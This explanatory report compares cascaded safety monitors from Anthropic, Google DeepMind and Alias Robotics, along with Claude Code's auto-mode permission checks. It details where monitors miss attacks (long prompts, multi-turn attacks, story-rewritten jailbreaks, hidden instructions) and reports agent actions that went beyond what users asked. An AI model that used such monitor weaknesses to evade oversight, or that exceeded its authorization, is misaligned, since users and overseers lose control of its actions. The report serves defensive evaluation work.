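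In the final design, the probe rescores each exchange as Claude writes, so the system can still escalate a reply that starts harmlessly. For escalated exchanges, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and compares the sum with a cut-off. A very high probe score can therefore outweigh a classifier score that weakly suggests the exchange is harmless, whereas a simple confirmation rule would lose that information.

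Anthropic tested the design in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, running it on live traffic to see what it would refuse. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a flag. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, each exchange uses on average about 0.055 times the compute of a classifier call, compared with 0.43 times for the earlier cascade, which is the eightfold saving the researchers report.

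Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for an earlier system. The first system in the table already refused just 0.073%, and the second and third refused less than the new design, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit is that it uses little compute.

OpenAI's first tier has a simpler task. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the GPT-5 system card, it is a fast classifier that decides whether content is about biology, and only such content goes on to the second check, which takes more compute. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful intention, so the first tier can be small and still miss little. But it also escalates harmless biology content, such as students' homework, and a request that disguises its subject with code words may never reach the second tier.

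### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The probes read only the prompt, so unlike Anthropic's system, they can't catch harm that first appears in the reply.

Their cascade sends prompts with scores in a middle band to a second language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to classify them. They compare systems by a weighted average of all errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. By this measure, Flash alone has an error of 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. Escalating 8% of prompts to Flash gives a lower error than either.

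The cascade can beat both because the two checks are good at different things.

| Test | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses on attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
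| Misses on known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses on attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash makes the cascade worse, because wrong answers from Flash replace correct ones from the probe.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the error bars overlap. They also drew the curve of cost against error by trying different cut-offs on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one setting, but any bias it introduced would make the cascade look better than it is.

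They report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The setting that escalates 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash if those prompts were of average length. The reported figure presumably comes from a setting that escalates less, or the escalated prompts are unusually short, so a team that escalates 8% of its own prompts can't count on saving as much.

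The tests on long prompts show how badly a first stage can fail on traffic it wasn't trained for. The simplest probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, since a few harmful sentences barely change the average. A cascade built on it could pass nearly all of those attacks as harmless without sending them to Flash. The selected probe instead scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

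Google has put probes into production to detect cyberattack misuse, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this. Their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attackers.

### A prototype whose second stage adds little

In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that can either score a request in about 8 ms without writing anything or write out a verdict as an ordinary language model would. The company Alias Robotics has released the model's weights, so outsiders can repeat these tests, unlike Anthropic's or Google's.

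One test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised requests. The cascade escalated requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Arrangement | Requests with a written verdict | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast score, cut-off 0.3 | none | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast score, cut-off 0.2 | none | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade | about 34% | 94.4% | 14.8% |
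| Written verdict for every request | all | 96.6% | 14.3% |

The cascade catches fewer harmful requests than the full judge and raises false alarms at about the same rate. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that its advantage on this task is lower cost, since it writes a verdict for only a third of the requests.

Even that is doubtful if the fast score is used alone with the lower cut-off of 0.2. Outside the middle band, the cascade flags anything above 0.2. It therefore flags a request that scores 0.25 at once, but gives a more suspicious one that scores 0.5 a second reading that may release it. Compared with using the fast score alone at 0.2, adding the second stage can only remove flags. The percentages imply that it read about 750 requests and removed flags from about 3 harmless ones and 22 harmful ones. Most teams would do better to skip the second stage here and save its cost, or at least to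 start the band at 0.2.

Results differed on other tasks. In a test of code review, the fast score was right 84.1% of the time and the written verdict 88.8%, averaged over vulnerable and safe code, and the cascade reached 90.2%. Mayoral-Vilches attributes such gains to the two modes making different mistakes. In a test of recognising whether a model had refused a request, the fast score was right 96.5% of the time and the written verdict 76.7%. The cascade reached only 82.3% because it sent the uncertain cases to the less accurate judge. A team should check that its slower stage is more accurate on the hard cases it will receive, not just on average.

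A cut-off that works for one task may also fail on another. When the fast score was used to detect hidden instructions in documents, it ranked 165 attacks above 70 harmless documents almost perfectly. But Mayoral-Vilches had fixed the cut-off beforehand at 0.5, a value taken from another task. The scores were too low for that cut-off, so the detector caught only 21 of the attacks. A cut-off of 0.2 would have caught 88, still without a false alarm.

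### Permission checks in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for approval before most actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement for these requests that combines code rules with a cascade of model checks, an approach the refund assistant could also use.

According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that deny an action or require asking the user take effect before the model reads anything. Other rules allow actions that can do little damage, such as reading a file, searching text, or editing files inside the project, where version control can undo a mistake. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the model.

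A rule that clears too much would let harmful commands skip the later checks. Many users had told Claude Code to allow any command that starts the Python interpreter, which in effect allows anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 43% of active users of the command-line version had a rule of this kind, and another 5% allowed every shell command. Auto mode sets such rules aside and keeps narrow ones.

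The model then checks the action in up to two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no with a single token, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before it decides. The second stage reuses nearly all the computation from the first, because only the final instruction differs.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
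|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

This is a confirmation rule, so, as expected, the second stage reduces wrongful blocks but increases misses. Per 10,000 ordinary actions, it prevents about 810 wrongful blocks. Per 1,000 attempts to leak data, it releases 39 that the first stage had caught. The 17% figure is the most worrying but also the least precise, since it is based on 52 cases, which are consistent with a true rate from about 8% to 30%.

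In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history.

The judge model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent read. This stops the agent from persuading the judge to approve an action, and prevents instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the judge. But if the agent proposes to delete a particular job, the judge has no way to check whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

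If false alarms are independent and occur on 0.4% of ordinary actions, a session with 100 such actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode therefore tells the agent why it blocked an action and lets it try a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans and published more tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the result is better evidence than a retest on known cases. But Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so the result isn't a miss rate for ordinary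 use.

In another outside evaluation, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there was almost nothing for the checks to stop. The test was more informative about OpenAI's competing agent, where automatic review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its review.

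Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the users and their work.

The study of human reviewers is the most useful for anyone planning to make a person the last stage of a cascade. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a programming task and replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through, so adding them as a second veto would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

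The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. People seem to check more carefully when they are asked less often and about something more substantial. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval.
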